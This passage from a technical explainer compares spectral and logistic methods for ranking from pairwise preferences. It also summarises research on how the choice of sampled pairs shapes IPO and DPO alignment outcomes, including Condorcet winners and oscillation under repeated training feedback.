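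This stability comes with sensitivity to rarely compared pairs in finite samples. Suppose people have compared A with C and B with C thousands of times but A with B only once. Rank Centrality gives that single vote the same weight as the thousands of votes on each other pair. The estimated strengths of A, B and C are about 0.66, 0.14 and 0.21 if A wins the vote, and about 0.06, 0.81 and 0.13 if B wins. The vote barely changes the logistic fit, which stays close to the last row of the table. Rank Centrality's target does not depend on the sampling frequencies, but the method needs enough comparisons of every pair to reach it.

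The two limits can put different items first even when people compare every pair equally often. Suppose A beats B 25% of the time, B beats C 40% of the time, and A always beats C. Logistic fitting puts A first because A has the highest average win rate. The chain puts B first, with a strength of 0.43 against 0.39 for A, because B's wins over a strong opponent count for more. Neither ranking is wrong, since there are no true scores to recover.

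Some other spectral methods lack this fixed target. The limit of Luce Spectral Ranking changes with the sampling, as the table shows. Its iterated version and the linear version of spectral ranking regression depend on the choice of pairs, as the logistic fit does.

Logistic fitting has been tested on text as well as studied in theory. Sun et al. and Pukdee et al. trained reward models on language-model features and measured how accuracy changed with the pairs. The statements about Rank Centrality are calculated from its transition probabilities and apply to models that give each item its own score. Neither group tested a spectral method, so their experiments don't show whether Rank Centrality's different limit would give better or worse rankings of real responses.

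### Sampling when preferences train the policy directly

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons with the same logistic loss. It scores each response by a multiple of the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the original model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss instead, which makes the solution easier to analyse.

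Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied how the choice of pairs affects the result. If both responses in a comparison come from a distribution μ, the IPO policy gives response i a probability proportional to

π_ref(i) × exp(β Σ_j μ_j p_ij),

where π_ref is the original model, p_ii is one half, and a larger β allows the policy to move further from it. The sum is the response's average win rate against the sampled opponents.

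In the three-response example, equal sampling gives average win rates of 0.60 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.37 for C. If C makes up 80% of the samples and A and B 10% each, the rates become 0.60, 0.72 and 0.46, and B overtakes A. A is then compared with B an eighth as often as either is compared with C, so logistic fitting would also rank B above A.

In the example, A is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. Yurong Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. For any given set, some distribution does, and it can be one that samples the preferred responses more often. IPO keeps the correct order under any sampling distribution when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which the example violates.

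Repeated training creates a feedback loop, because the new policy generates the next round's responses. Let λ be the share of samples that come from the current policy, and let α measure how far the reference model follows it. Suppose three responses form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each wins with probability ½ + a. The policy keeps oscillating near the even mixture if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

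With win rates of 70% and a fixed reference model, oscillation requires βλ to exceed 8.7. If α is 0.9, a βλ of 3.8 is enough. When preferences are strongly transitive, strong feedback instead concentrates nearly all the probability on one response. A fixed reference model, smaller updates and more samples from a fixed source make the process more stable. The analysis of DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions.

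Yurong Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, a data set in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each prompt, they took four responses, chose an attribute at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, stronger feedback increased oscillations in the cyclic sets and concentration in the strongly transitive ones. Choosing attributes at random helped create the cycles, so the 118 cases don't show how often people's own preferences are cyclic. The simulation also updated four probabilities by formula instead of retraining a language model, so it tests the predicted dynamics on realistic preferences but doesn't show how large the effects would be in a full training run.
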